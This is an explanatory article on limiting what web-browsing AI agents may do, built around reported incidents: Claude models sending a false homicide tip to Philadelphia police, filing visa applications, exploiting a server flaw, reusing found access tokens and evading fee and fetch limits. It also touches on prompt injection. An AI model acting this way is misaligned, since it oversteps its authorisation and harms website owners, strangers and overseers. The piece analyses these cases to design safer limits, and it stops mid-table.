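# Permission scoping for AI agents on the web: why bans on logins and purchases can leave form submission open

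## What an agent on the web can do, and where its limits can be set

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly observing the current state, choosing an action and receiving the result. On the web, it can do what a person does in a browser, such as open pages, click and type. These agents are now ordinary consumer products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put a browser into its desktop app, and the company's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests using the browser to fill in a form, pull numbers from a dashboard or work through a web portal.

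Some of these actions have a side effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent's own workspace, such as a new record in a company's database or a message in someone's inbox. People who send an agent onto the web therefore try to limit its permission scope, the full set of actions they authorise for the task. They often do this with a short list of bans, such as bans on logins and purchases, which leaves open whatever the list's author did not think of. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Claude model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

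### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the browser only through a program that the developer runs. Some of the text the model produces is a request for an action in a fixed format. The program reads the request, carries it out in a real browser and sends back the result.

Anthropic's developer guide *Browser use tool* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The model requests two actions, going to the address and reading the page. The developer's program runs both and returns the page as text, with one element per line. Each element, such as a link called "Getting started", a text box called "Search docs" or a button called "Search", has a reference tag that the model can use to select it. To search the site, the model requests three actions in a row: clicking the text box, typing "install" and pressing Enter. The browser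 loads the results, the program reports the new address, and the model reads the page and chooses what to do next. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without requesting another action. Developers usually also cap the number of turns.

Some pages have no usable text structure, such as those that draw their whole interface as an image. On these pages, the program sends a screenshot and the model gives the coordinates of the point to click. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* extends this method to an entire desktop. OpenAI's equivalent tool has nine basic actions: click, double click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot. Anthropic's browser tool has 31 actions, of which 27 are on by default. Neither list includes "log in", "buy" or "send". An agent does each of these through a series of clicks and keystrokes on a particular page, and the request that reaches the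 developer's program may contain only an instruction to click element 5.

The model can also request several actions in a single turn, so it can fill in a box and press Enter before anyone has looked at the state in between. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write a short script to operate the browser or desktop, which lets one request contain many actions, along with loops and conditions.

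An agent's limits affect four parties. The developer builds the application, runs the program that drives the browser and usually writes the standing instructions. The user supplies the task. The website owner receives whatever the agent sends. The fourth party is the person a submission concerns, such as the patient in an appointment request, the tenant in a complaint or the victim's relative in a murder tip. That person wrote none of the instructions, cannot watch the agent work and may learn of the form only when someone acts on it. The developer and the user choose the limits, but much of the harm from a badly chosen limit falls on the website owner and the person concerned.

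### Where a limit can sit

A limit can sit in the written instruction, in the model's own judgement, or in software around the model.

A written instruction, such as "do not log in and do not buy anything", is the easiest of these limits to set and change. It can also cover things that no program could easily test for, such as "do not contact anyone on my behalf". But the model receives it as text, alongside everything else it reads, including web pages, and the instruction works only as far as the model follows it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds in a page over those of the developer. Attackers exploit this weakness by planting text to divert the agent, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic has trained the model to resist such text and added software that scans for it, but still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

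Even an unambiguous limit is not enforced if it exists only as text. The "wait" action, for instance, has a maximum of 30 seconds. Anthropic notes that its system tells Claude about such limits but does not enforce them, so the developer's program has to check them. Similarly, an action that the developer has switched off disappears from the list the model receives, but the model may still request it, and the program must be ready to return an error.

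Most instructions are much less precise than "30 seconds". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, contrast them with conventional access control, where software attaches permissions to roles and every access question has a yes-or-no answer. In their opening example, a woman asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her the suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. She loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions, and the agent's access to her mailbox did not give it permission to archive or delete anything.

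The model has to use its own judgement about anything the user's instruction doesn't cover. Unlike a rule, judgement can respond to a situation nobody foresaw. Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable it is by running 286 tasks on four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in all. They deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible, so that only the agent's own restraint could prevent them. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did at least one thing the user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning barely changed the average, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high.

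The researchers based their tasks on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and included the kinds of pressure present in such cases, so these figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But every combination overstepped in at least one run in ten, so a developer can't treat the model's judgement as a guarantee that an agent will stay within its authority.

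Outside enforcement means that software around the model applies a limit, which holds regardless of the model's output. This is possible because the model can only request actions. OpenAI's developer guide includes a small example in which the agent has to open the pickup details on a mock parcel page. The developer's program lets it only take a screenshot and left-click inside the rectangle of one control. Any other action, such as typing, scrolling or dragging, produces an error. The program also blocks all network requests from the page and checks the control's position again just before the click, in case the page has changed since the approval. If the model is confused or diverted by planted text and requests a click somewhere else, the program doesn't carry it out.

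That guarantee covers only actions that pass through the check, so a filter for single clicks doesn't stop a model that writes scripts unless the environment that runs the scripts applies the same rules. It also covers only distinctions the software can draw. In a companion example from OpenAI, the agent makes a visitor badge, and the program lets it type into the name box only if the text is exactly "Mira". This works because the developer wrote the page and knew the right answer beforehand. On an unfamiliar site, the program receives a click and its location, which may not show whether the click opens a menu or files a complaint.

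### Forbidding and permitting

Wherever a limit is set, whoever sets it must also decide what happens to actions it doesn't mention. A prohibition list allows any action it doesn't forbid, while an allowlist blocks any site or action it doesn't permit, a principle called default deny.

The choice between an allowlist and a prohibition list is independent of where the limit is set. "Only read pages on these two sites" is an allowlist, but if it is written in the agent's instructions, it depends on the model's compliance. Software that blocks a hundred shopping sites works whether or not the model complies, but it is still a prohibition list, so it leaves every other shopping site open.

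Computer security researchers studied this question long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) discussed shared computers on which each user should be able to do some things but not others. For example, an airline's reservation clerk might be able to make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list. One of their eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is to "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review, illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

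Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of any large system will think too little about some of its objects, and this default makes those objects safer. Second, an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something that should have been allowed, and people soon notice. But an error in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow something that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

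The second argument applies to web agents almost unchanged. If an allowlist omits a site the task needs, the agent will stop and the user will soon find out. A harmful action missing from a prohibition list is harder to notice, because the agent can take it and still finish the task. The result may look good to the user, and the first person to learn of the problem could be a stranger who receives a message.

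Least privilege, another of the eight, requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. It is mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an agent that may do harm by mistake. An agent that compares prices by reading pages doesn't need to type into a contact form. OpenAI's *Computer use* similarly advises developers to decide up front which sites, accounts and actions to allow the agent.

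There are reasons to be cautious about a fifty-year-old rule. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mostly of files and programs, which a system's owner could list, and of a few operations, such as reading and writing. Nobody can list every page on the open web or the effects of every button, so a permission has to cover something coarser, like a whole site or a type of action. They also wrote that their principles were not absolute and "serve best as warnings", so a design that violates one deserves careful review but may turn out to be fine. One of their eight principles, psychological acceptability, even favors the opposite approach. They argued that people make errors when they must translate what they want to protect into a very different language. A short list of bans in plain English needs hardly any translation because it names the things its writer fears, which is probably a large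 part of why people keep writing such lists.

### Gaps and breaches

An agent with a list of prohibited actions can do harm in two ways, which an invented case illustrates. A woman moving house asks an agent to find out what local removal firms charge, and tells it not to log in anywhere or pay for anything.

Four of the firms publish no prices, so the agent fills in their "request a quote" forms with her address and a guessed moving date. By the next morning, one firm has turned down another customer to keep that date free for her. This is a gap, meaning a harmful action that no instruction forbade. If the agent then found a firm with a discount that expired at midnight and paid the deposit with a card saved in the browser, that would be a breach, because an instruction forbade it.

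Preventing the deposit would take an agent that follows its instructions more reliably, or software that blocks payments whatever the model requests. Neither would have stopped the four quote requests, because even perfect compliance with her two bans allowed them. Only a different rule could have stopped them. Had she written "read the firms' pages and do nothing else", sending the forms would have been a breach, and a program could have refused to type into them.

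Published figures do not always make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues count any action outside the user's authorisation, harmful or not, including actions the instruction never mentioned. In one of their tasks, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply there containing sensitive code. Their 19.2% is therefore not a rate of breaches. Vague wording also makes the distinction less clear. If the woman had added "and don't do anything I'd regret", the quote requests might fall on either side of it.

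## The false homicide tip and the visa applications

The main source for both events is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It covers unintended actions by Claude models on outside websites and systems, both in tests and in the company's own work, and sorts them into four categories. The examples below come from Bot Mutiny's news account, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and Park's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

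- Running commands on a server through a basic flaw in its software. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, needed a scientific tool on a university's server and could not reach it. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used this to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in the code and ran commands on the server through it.
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The Philadelphia tip belongs here, and so do the visa applications.
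- Getting round a restriction on data that requires a token or a fee. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. In another case it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.
- Using URL shortening services to get around limits in the fetch tool, with which Claude loads web pages. The tool accepts only addresses up to a certain length, so Claude used a free service to make long ones shorter.

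Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press, 2026). That definition fits the university server, the property map and the shortened addresses well, since in each case the agent found a technical way past something that blocked it. But an agent that submits a form is using the page as its owner intended, and usually nothing on the page will stop it. Even so, Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University calls unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action" in a comment in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

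Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police named themselves in a press release on the day the report came out. The New York Times reported the link to the State Department.

### The Philadelphia tip

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Bot Mutiny quotes its assignment as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The agent had to think of something a visitor might do on each page and then do it, so nobody at Anthropic picked the page or wrote the task.

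Anthropic instructed the agent never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. The company says "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". No rule mentioned forms, although the last one did restrict submissions. This list is Anthropic's summary, and the wording in the prompt may have differed.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the agent submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says the police department launched the site to gather tips on unsolved homicides. The form was on a page about a real killing and was meant for anyone with information. The agent wrote, in the first person, that it might have information about the case. It added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and placed this person near a street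 named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant and left the name and contact fields empty.

The message contains very little information. The street was real, because the agent took it from the case page, but the website gave no description of the perpetrator that the "someone" in the message could match. The name and phone number fields were blank, so an officer who wanted to follow up would have had nobody to call. The agent may have left them blank because it was under orders not to enter personal data. If so, it invented an anonymous witness while following the rules on its list.

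According to Anderson, the department didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told it, and then found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam. Novaknown quotes the department as saying that the tip was "never forwarded to the Real-Time Crime Center for investigative vetting or dissemination", and that the accompanying email was still in the spam folder. Anderson's paraphrase, that the tip never went to police, is slightly too strong, because the police run the form and the false statement did enter their records for a real case. The spam filter caught the email that would have alerted someone to it. The department also credits its human-review safeguards. No person had reviewed this tip, so it was not forwarded.

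The police could not check anything on Anthropic's side. Their press release attributes the submission to an AI model on Anthropic's word, and the company is also the only source for the assignment, the rules and the explanation. There is no obvious reason to doubt that account, since it makes the company look bad. Novaknown notes that Al Jazeera called this the first known instance of an AI sending a false tip to the authorities.

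Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. It adds that its view of these cases may change with further analysis. The explanation is plausible because the assignment asked for example tasks, and a model that treats the task as an example may treat the text it types the same way, much as a software tester types "John Smith, 1 Test Street" into an address form on a test page. But this page was live, and nothing in the message marked it as an example. The department objected that the AI had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", and that objection holds even if Anthropic's explanation is correct.

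Anthropic, which set the rule against destructive actions, takes it to have left form submissions open, which would make the tip a gap in the rules. That reading fits how programmers usually use the term, since a destructive action deletes or overwrites something and a tip form only adds a record. Arguably, though, a false sighting in a murder case is also destructive. It could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on somebody who lives on that street, and the victim's family might hear that a witness had come forward. If the rule did forbid the tip, it was so vague that the model could easily have missed that it applied to a web form.

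### The visa applications

Anthropic's agents also used the State Department's public website to submit 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas, which cover temporary stays such as tourism or study. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agents submitted one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August, and the department had processed none when the applications came to light.

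The agents were not supposed to be on that website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that they submitted the applications after practice environments failed to load. A practice environment is a mock site where an agent can fill in and submit a form without anyone receiving it. Park describes the same behavior in Anthropic's report, without naming the agency, and says the model went to the real form when the practice form would not open. This behavior is what Anthropic means by "persistence".

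Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) reproduces a New York Times sentence that described the agents as "acting on their own". That is true in the sense that no person pressed the button or sent them to the State Department. But the idea of filling in forms came from Anthropic's test, which had given the agents practice forms, and they carried on with the task in the wrong place.

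It is harder to establish whether anyone had told them to stop before submitting, though someone had for at least some forms on a government website. Anderson reports that in an incident separate from the Philadelphia one, the model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website "instead of stopping before submission". According to Novaknown, the instruction was to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Anthropic said that "several times Claude mistakenly submitted the form instead", because it expected another page to ask for confirmation.

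Neither account explicitly links that instruction to the visa applications. Novaknown calls the test with the stop instruction "related" to the visa case, which could mean a different test, and Anderson does not identify the website. But both describe agents filling in forms and making several unintended submissions on a government website, so they probably describe the same test or two versions of it. If so, the agents made two errors, first moving from the practice form to the real one and then pressing a button they mistook for the second-to-last step.

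Anthropic's account of the button is plausible. Many websites show a summary and a confirmation button after the last field, while many others submit the form at once. An agent used to the first kind could click "Continue" to reach a summary and submit the form instead. As with the tip, the explanation depends on Anthropic's own reading of its records.

Park lists two models for the whole form category: Claude Haiku 4.5 and an undisclosed research model that was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Since Haiku sent the police tip, the research model probably sent at least some of the government forms. The Mythos models appear in the server and data cases but not in this category. Their absence does not show that stronger models are better at telling which button is final, because they may have done fewer tasks with forms, and Anthropic has not published a comparison.

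### Twenty submissions out of an unknown number of runs

Anthropic repeats a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, because a model does it a little differently on each attempt, or run. How often the agent went wrong in August therefore depends on how many runs produced the 19 applications. Assuming one application per failed run, the agent went wrong almost one time in ten if there were 200 runs, or about once in 260 if there were 5,000.

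The company has not said which is closer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts (records of runs) that Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. The company says only that the agent "several times" sent forms it should have left unsent. Readers therefore cannot compare the frequency of these cases with the 19.2% of runs in which Zhang and colleagues saw agents exceed their authority, or use them to estimate how often an agent on an ordinary errand will send a form by mistake.

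Anthropic also does not say how many forms the agent submitted in the Philadelphia test. It presents its cases as examples, so the single police tip does not show that the agent submitted only one form. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms and the pages came up at random, so the agent may well have submitted others, such as newsletter sign-ups or call-back requests. Most of these would have done little harm, and Anthropic might not have counted them as "sensitive", but each would have been a message to a real organisation from a customer who did not exist.

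Anthropic's findings also depended on where it looked. Its review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests, in which a model deliberately attacks a test system and should have no internet access. It then widened the review to runs in which Claude could reach the internet, looking first for incidents as severe as the intrusions it had already disclosed that summer. It found none, then searched for milder cases such as these. In October the company was still reviewing a much larger pool of low-risk transcripts and its own internal use of Claude, so the published cases are a minimum. It said it would report what else it found.

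Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. That seems right for both events, but mostly because of what happened on the recipients' side. A spam filter in Philadelphia hid the tip, and the State Department had not acted on the incomplete applications. If an officer had opened the email, or if the agents had filled in every box on the visa form, strangers would have spent time on people who did not exist, even though the agents' conduct would have been no worse.

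### A gap and a probable breach

The two events look alike to the recipients, because in each one a government office received a form with no real person behind it. But they came about in ways that differed even before the agent typed anything.

The Philadelphia test put the agent on a live site and required it to make up its own task. Sending a tip is an obvious thing to do on a page with a tip form, and no rule prohibited it unless "destructive" is read broadly. Persistence, as Anthropic defines it, hardly explains the agent's action, because there was no block or restriction to work around. The agent did roughly what the assignment asked, in a place where doing so was harmful. Training a model to give up more readily when it is stuck would not prevent this.

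In the visa case, the agent was supposed to work on a mock site but switched to the live one when the mock site failed. If the stop instruction applied, submitting the form breached it, even though the agent, on Anthropic's account, meant to comply. It was wrong about what the next click would do. Making such an agent more obedient would not help much, because it would still need a better idea of where a form ends, or software that blocks the click.

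The classification changes if the stop instruction belonged to a different test. The agents would then have had permission to submit the practice form. Whether using the real one was a breach would depend on whether the task writers specified "use only the practice page" or just assumed it. Task writers often assume it because they expect the practice page to load.

Different wording could have prohibited the tip. "Do not submit any form" would have done so, but it would also have ruled out some harmless uses of forms, such as searching a site. "Do not send anything to a person or an organisation" would have prohibited the tip and still allowed searches. There is some reason to think Haiku would have complied, because the published accounts don't show it logging in or buying anything, and it left the personal fields blank. A tester who still wanted to see the agent handle forms could have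 used "fill in the form, but stop before submitting it".

That compromise is the rule that failed on the government website. It works only if the agent can tell which click is the last one. An agent that expects a confirmation page can break the rule while trying to follow it. A stricter version, such as "press no button after you have started typing", would remove the guesswork, but the agent could not get past the first page of a multi-page form.

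For the visa applications, a more useful instruction would have said where the agent could work and what to do if that place was unavailable, such as "Use only the practice form at this address. If it does not load, stop and report that." According to Park, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also notes that people give agents vague tasks every day, so careful test instructions would not solve the problem for ordinary users.

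Neither of the agents' two errors would have done much damage alone. Pressing the button on the practice form would have sent nothing to the State Department, and actually stopping before the last step on the live site would have left at most an unfinished draft. A rule about the page's address would therefore have prevented the applications, even if the agents had misjudged every button. Such a rule is also easier to follow than one about buttons, because an agent can read a page's address before typing anything but often can't know what a button does until it presses it.

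## Why a list of forbidden actions leaves gaps

The Philadelphia instructions prohibited five actions, but the agent still sent the police a false witness statement. Adding "or submit a tip form" would have prevented that message, but the next random page might have had a petition, a job advertisement or a restaurant's booking form. A longer list helps, but it still doesn't cover actions its author didn't anticipate.

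### The gap as a set

Let H be the set of actions the list's author would object to, assuming the author minds harm to strangers as well as to themselves, and let P be the set of actions the list forbids. The gap, H \ P, contains every action the author would object to but didn't forbid. The list also blocks some harmless actions, P \ H, such as logging in to a demonstration account that a software company offers to visitors.

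The size of the gap in practice also depends on what the agent can do. Let A be the set of actions it can take, given its tools and the sites it can reach. The practical gap is the part of H \ P that lies inside A. If the agent can only read public pages, this part is nearly empty, and even a blank list does little harm. A new ability adds actions to A without removing any, so the practical gap can grow or stay the same, but it can't shrink. Suppose someone writes a two-item list for an agent that can't attach files. If a later update lets the agent attach them, it can send an employer a job application with a CV, and the same list becomes less adequate.

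New sites have a similar effect, though a list works better on them than one might expect. A ban on logins covers the login page of a site that opens next year, because it applies to a type of action rather than to particular buttons, and this is why short lists work as well as they do. But the new site may also have a button that reports a pothole to the council, and if no type on the list covers that button, the gap grows. In the Philadelphia test, which used random pages, A included much of the public web.

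Adding items to the list shrinks the gap but also blocks more harmless actions, because each item covers a whole class of actions. A ban on submitting forms, for example, stops harmful submissions but also rules out site searches.

The danger of a gap is better measured by expected harm than by the number of actions in it, because a gap may contain a thousand trivial actions and one terrible one. Expected harm is the probability that the agent takes each action multiplied by the harm that action would do, added up over all the actions. Repeated runs increase the total. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of sending a harmful form on each run, a user who runs it once will probably never see the problem, but a company that runs it 5,000 times should expect about five such forms.

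### Why logins and purchases come to mind first

People who write these lists probably picture harm to themselves. An agent that logs in can read the user's mail or change the user's settings, and an agent that buys something spends the user's money. A false tip harms strangers rather than the user, and they aren't around when the user writes the instruction. In a statement that Anderson quotes, the Philadelphia police listed those harmed as "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

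Website design may encourage this habit. Password and card fields look much the same everywhere, and the user must supply what goes in them. Someone deciding how to limit an agent might consider only what they would have to entrust to it, such as a password, a card and a home address. Many forms require none of these. The police form accepted tips without a name or contact details, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

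This explanation is not a measured finding. Researchers could test it by asking a few hundred people to write limits for a web agent, then counting how many of the banned actions would hurt the writer and how many would hurt someone else.

Anthropic's list only partly fits this explanation. The agent had no customer whose money needed protecting, but the list still banned purchases. It also banned creating accounts, which protects the website at least as much as it protects Anthropic. The company therefore seems to have given some thought to outsiders but still missed the tip form. It may have reused a list written for agents with real customers, or assumed that "anything destructive" would cover the rest.

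### Two ways to read a list

An incomplete list of forbidden actions can suggest that an action it omits is allowed. If a landlord's notice bans dogs, a tenant with a cat may conclude that the landlord thought about pets and decided to allow cats. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that to express one thing is to exclude the other. On this reading, an agent whose instructions ban only logins and purchases has permission to send contact forms.

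Courts apply this maxim cautiously. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the US Supreme Court said it has force only when the listed items belong to an associated group, so that a reader can infer that the author left something out on purpose. The landlord's notice arguably meets this condition, since someone who bans dogs is very unlikely to have overlooked cats. "No logins or purchases" meets it much less well, because tip forms don't belong to any obvious group with logins and purchases, and the author most likely never thought of them.

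The agent sees only the written instructions, so it can't tell whether the user forgot an action or meant to allow it. A longer list can make this worse. Someone who bans five separate things, including creating an account, appears to have thought the subject through, so anything missing looks more like a deliberate permission. Each new ban leaves fewer actions uncovered but may also make the agent more confident that the remaining ones are allowed.

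The alternative is to read a rule by its purpose and extend it to cases that fit the purpose but not the wording. New York's highest court did this in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The state's law on wills had no exception for heirs who murder, so by its wording he could inherit. The majority refused to let him because it thought the legislators could not have intended that result. A dissenting judge objected that the court had no authority to add a penalty that was not in the law.

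An agent that reads its instructions this way has to infer why its user banned logins and purchases, and two items are little evidence. The user may have wanted to protect their own money and accounts, which an anonymous police tip doesn't threaten, or to stop the agent from leaving a lasting mark on other people's systems, which the tip clearly would. Anthropic's five items are more informative. A new account on a random website poses little risk to the company, so the ban on creating one suggests the second purpose, as does the ban on submitting anything destructive. An agent that considered the purpose of the whole list would have had good reason not to submit the tip form.

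Reading a rule by its purpose is risky because it can loosen the rule as well as tighten it. Suppose an agent decides that the ban on logins exists to protect the user's private data. It then finds a shared password on a public page, reasons that nobody's private data is at stake, and logs in. Anthropic has already seen Claude work around restrictions to finish a task, so this is a realistic worry. A safer convention is to let the reason for a ban extend it to new cases but never exempt a case that the wording covers. The agent would then refuse some harmless logins, but the user could lift the ban for those. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually read instructions by their purpose.

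### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to a principal, someone who hires another person to do a job. Ideally, the principal would write a complete contingent contract, which sets out the reward or penalty for every action in every possible situation.

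In practice, nobody can write such a contract. The drafters fail to foresee some situations and decide that others aren't worth the effort of covering. They also leave out terms that would cost too much to enforce or that they can't describe clearly enough. Even a simple deal, such as $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, doesn't settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

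Anyone who writes instructions for a web agent faces most of these difficulties. The writer may never think of tip forms, or may think of a dozen kinds of form and not bother to list them. The problem of description arises when the writer wants to ban "forms that matter" but can't find words that distinguish them from search boxes. More drafting does not help much. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which takes up the same comparison, notes that attempts at complete contracts end up "complex and strange". A list of forty bans would probably end up that way too, and it would still omit something.

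Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about reward functions, the scoring rules that designers use to train an AI system. Their comparison with contracts also applies easily to written instructions, which look more like a contract than a scoring rule does. Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, earning a reward for each box and nothing else. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on vases.

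A human mover with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is because law and custom add implied terms to the written ones. The mover knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. She and her employer can rely on these implied terms when they make the deal, so they can safely leave much out of the written contract.

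Like the vase, the police tip form was something the instructions didn't mention. A company might hire a temp to try out "example tasks" on random webpages and give her the same five bans. Even without a sixth ban, she would almost certainly not tell the police that she had seen somebody near the scene of a murder. She would realise that a detective might read the message, that lying to the police can be a crime, and that her employer would be appalled.

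*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* is a conceptual argument without experiments, and part of it is out of date. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need tools for predicting which actions a community would condemn. Language models have since learned a great deal about this from human writing, and a current model would very likely say that sending the police a false tip is wrong. If Anthropic is right that Claude was only producing example content, the agent may have learned the norm but not recognised that it applied, because it did not take the tip to be real.

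Economists call the authority to decide what a contract doesn't cover a control right. In one standard result, the parties do best when this right goes to the one whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on the value they produce together. A list of forbidden actions gives the agent the control right over everything not on the list. That is sensible for choosing which link to open, because nobody wants to be consulted about each one. It makes much less sense for messages to strangers, because the user knows far better than the agent which messages they are prepared to stand behind. The user can take that decision back with one sentence: "If something would reach another person and I haven't asked for it, leave it to me."

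People sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Similarly, if an agent stops and reports back, its user doesn't have to foresee the police form when writing the instructions and can decide what to do about it once the agent has found it.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow compares a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Someone has to work out the right number before the rule takes effect, while the standard is easy to write but leaves drivers, and later the courts, to work out what counts as excessive. Kaplow argues that rules work better for situations that come up often, because the lawmaker does the work once for everybody, and that standards work better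 for situations that are rare and varied.

"Do not log in" is a rule, while "do not submit anything destructive" is a standard. Kaplow's argument supports using both for web agents. If a company runs a test thousands of times, spending a day on precise rules is worthwhile because it adds very little work per run. But if each run starts on a different random page, many situations will be new, and a precise rule written in advance will miss some of them.

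Standards also work less well for agents than in law. If a driver misjudges what "excessive" means, a court can correct the mistake and award damages, and other drivers can learn from the decision. An agent interprets "destructive" by itself just before it clicks, so nobody reviews its interpretation in time, and the website may have no way to withdraw a submitted form.

### Forbidding effects

An instruction can combine some of a rule's precision with some of a standard's breadth by forbidding an effect that the agent can treat as a question of fact. For example, "Send nothing to anyone outside this test" doesn't mention forms, but it covers tips, applications and complaints, including those on sites the author has never seen. With this instruction, P expands along with A, because the ban covers any new way of contacting people outside the test as soon as the agent can use it.

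Wording a ban in terms of effects is not enough by itself. Anthropic's ban on submitting anything destructive was worded this way, but it required the agent to judge how bad a result would be. It was much clearer that a police department outside the test would receive the message.

Such an instruction should also give its reason and say what the agent should do if something blocks it or if it is unsure. A version for a test on real websites might read:

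> Read pages, and use search boxes and filters freely. Do not send anything to anyone outside this test. That includes messages, applications, reports, votes, bookings and anything else a person or organisation might act on. These are real websites, and the people who run them do not know about the test. If the practice page does not load, or you cannot tell what a button will do, stop and report how far you got. Stopping there counts as completing the task.

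This version still contains a list, but the items are now examples of a general ban. The words "anything else" are meant to prevent the *expressio unius* reading, in which a petition would be allowed because the list doesn't mention it. Lawyers write "including without limitation" for the same purpose.

The reason takes up only one sentence, and the agent learns from it that the sites are real, a fact Claude apparently failed to take into account in Philadelphia. The reason also helps with cases that the instruction's wording doesn't settle. For example, the agent may come across a chat window and be unable to tell whether a person or a program will answer. Because it knows the site's staff are unaware of the test, it has grounds to leave the window alone.

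The sentences about stopping address the conditions under which Claude has made unwanted form submissions. Slashdot quotes Anthropic as saying that these generally occurred when a test's instructions were ambiguous or when a faulty setup kept Claude from using the dummy forms. Anthropic saw them in OSWorld, a public test of computer use; in Odysseys, a test of long tasks; and in its own internal work. A single badly worded prompt is therefore unlikely to have caused them all.

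Research on how employers reward workers also gives a reason to tell an agent explicitly that stopping counts as success. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research showing that when employers heavily reward the duties they can measure, workers neglect the others, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend their time on test preparation. Whether an agent finished its task is often easy to measure, but its consideration for strangers is not. According to Slashdot, Anthropic says that a model whose training rewards workarounds may use them elsewhere. One sentence in a prompt may not overcome a habit learned in training, but at least it doesn't add to the pressure to finish.

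"Stop if you are unsure" only works when the agent is unsure. The agent that expected one more confirmation page on the government forms was confident and wrong, so the instruction would not have helped. Stopping also causes inconvenience, and how much depends on who is waiting. A tester who repeats a task a thousand times loses almost nothing when one run ends early, but someone who comes home to a half-finished errand may well delete the instruction before the next one.

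Few users will write a paragraph like this for every task. A developer can write it once in the standing instructions and let users add exceptions.

### Ten actions under two instructions

The table compares how the two-item list and the shortest form of the effect-based ban apply to ten actions. In each case, an agent is exploring live websites as part of a test, and nobody has asked it to take the action.

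| Action | Who is affected | "Do not log in or buy anything" | "Send nothing to anyone outside this test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a site | Practically nobody | Allowed | Allowed on an ordinary reading, forbidden on a literal one |
| Answering a cookie banner | The site, and perhaps its advertisers | Allowed | Unclear |
| Signing up for a newsletter | The publisher and the owner of the email address | Allowed | Forbidden |
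| Sending a contact message | The staff who read and answer it | Allowed | Forbidden |
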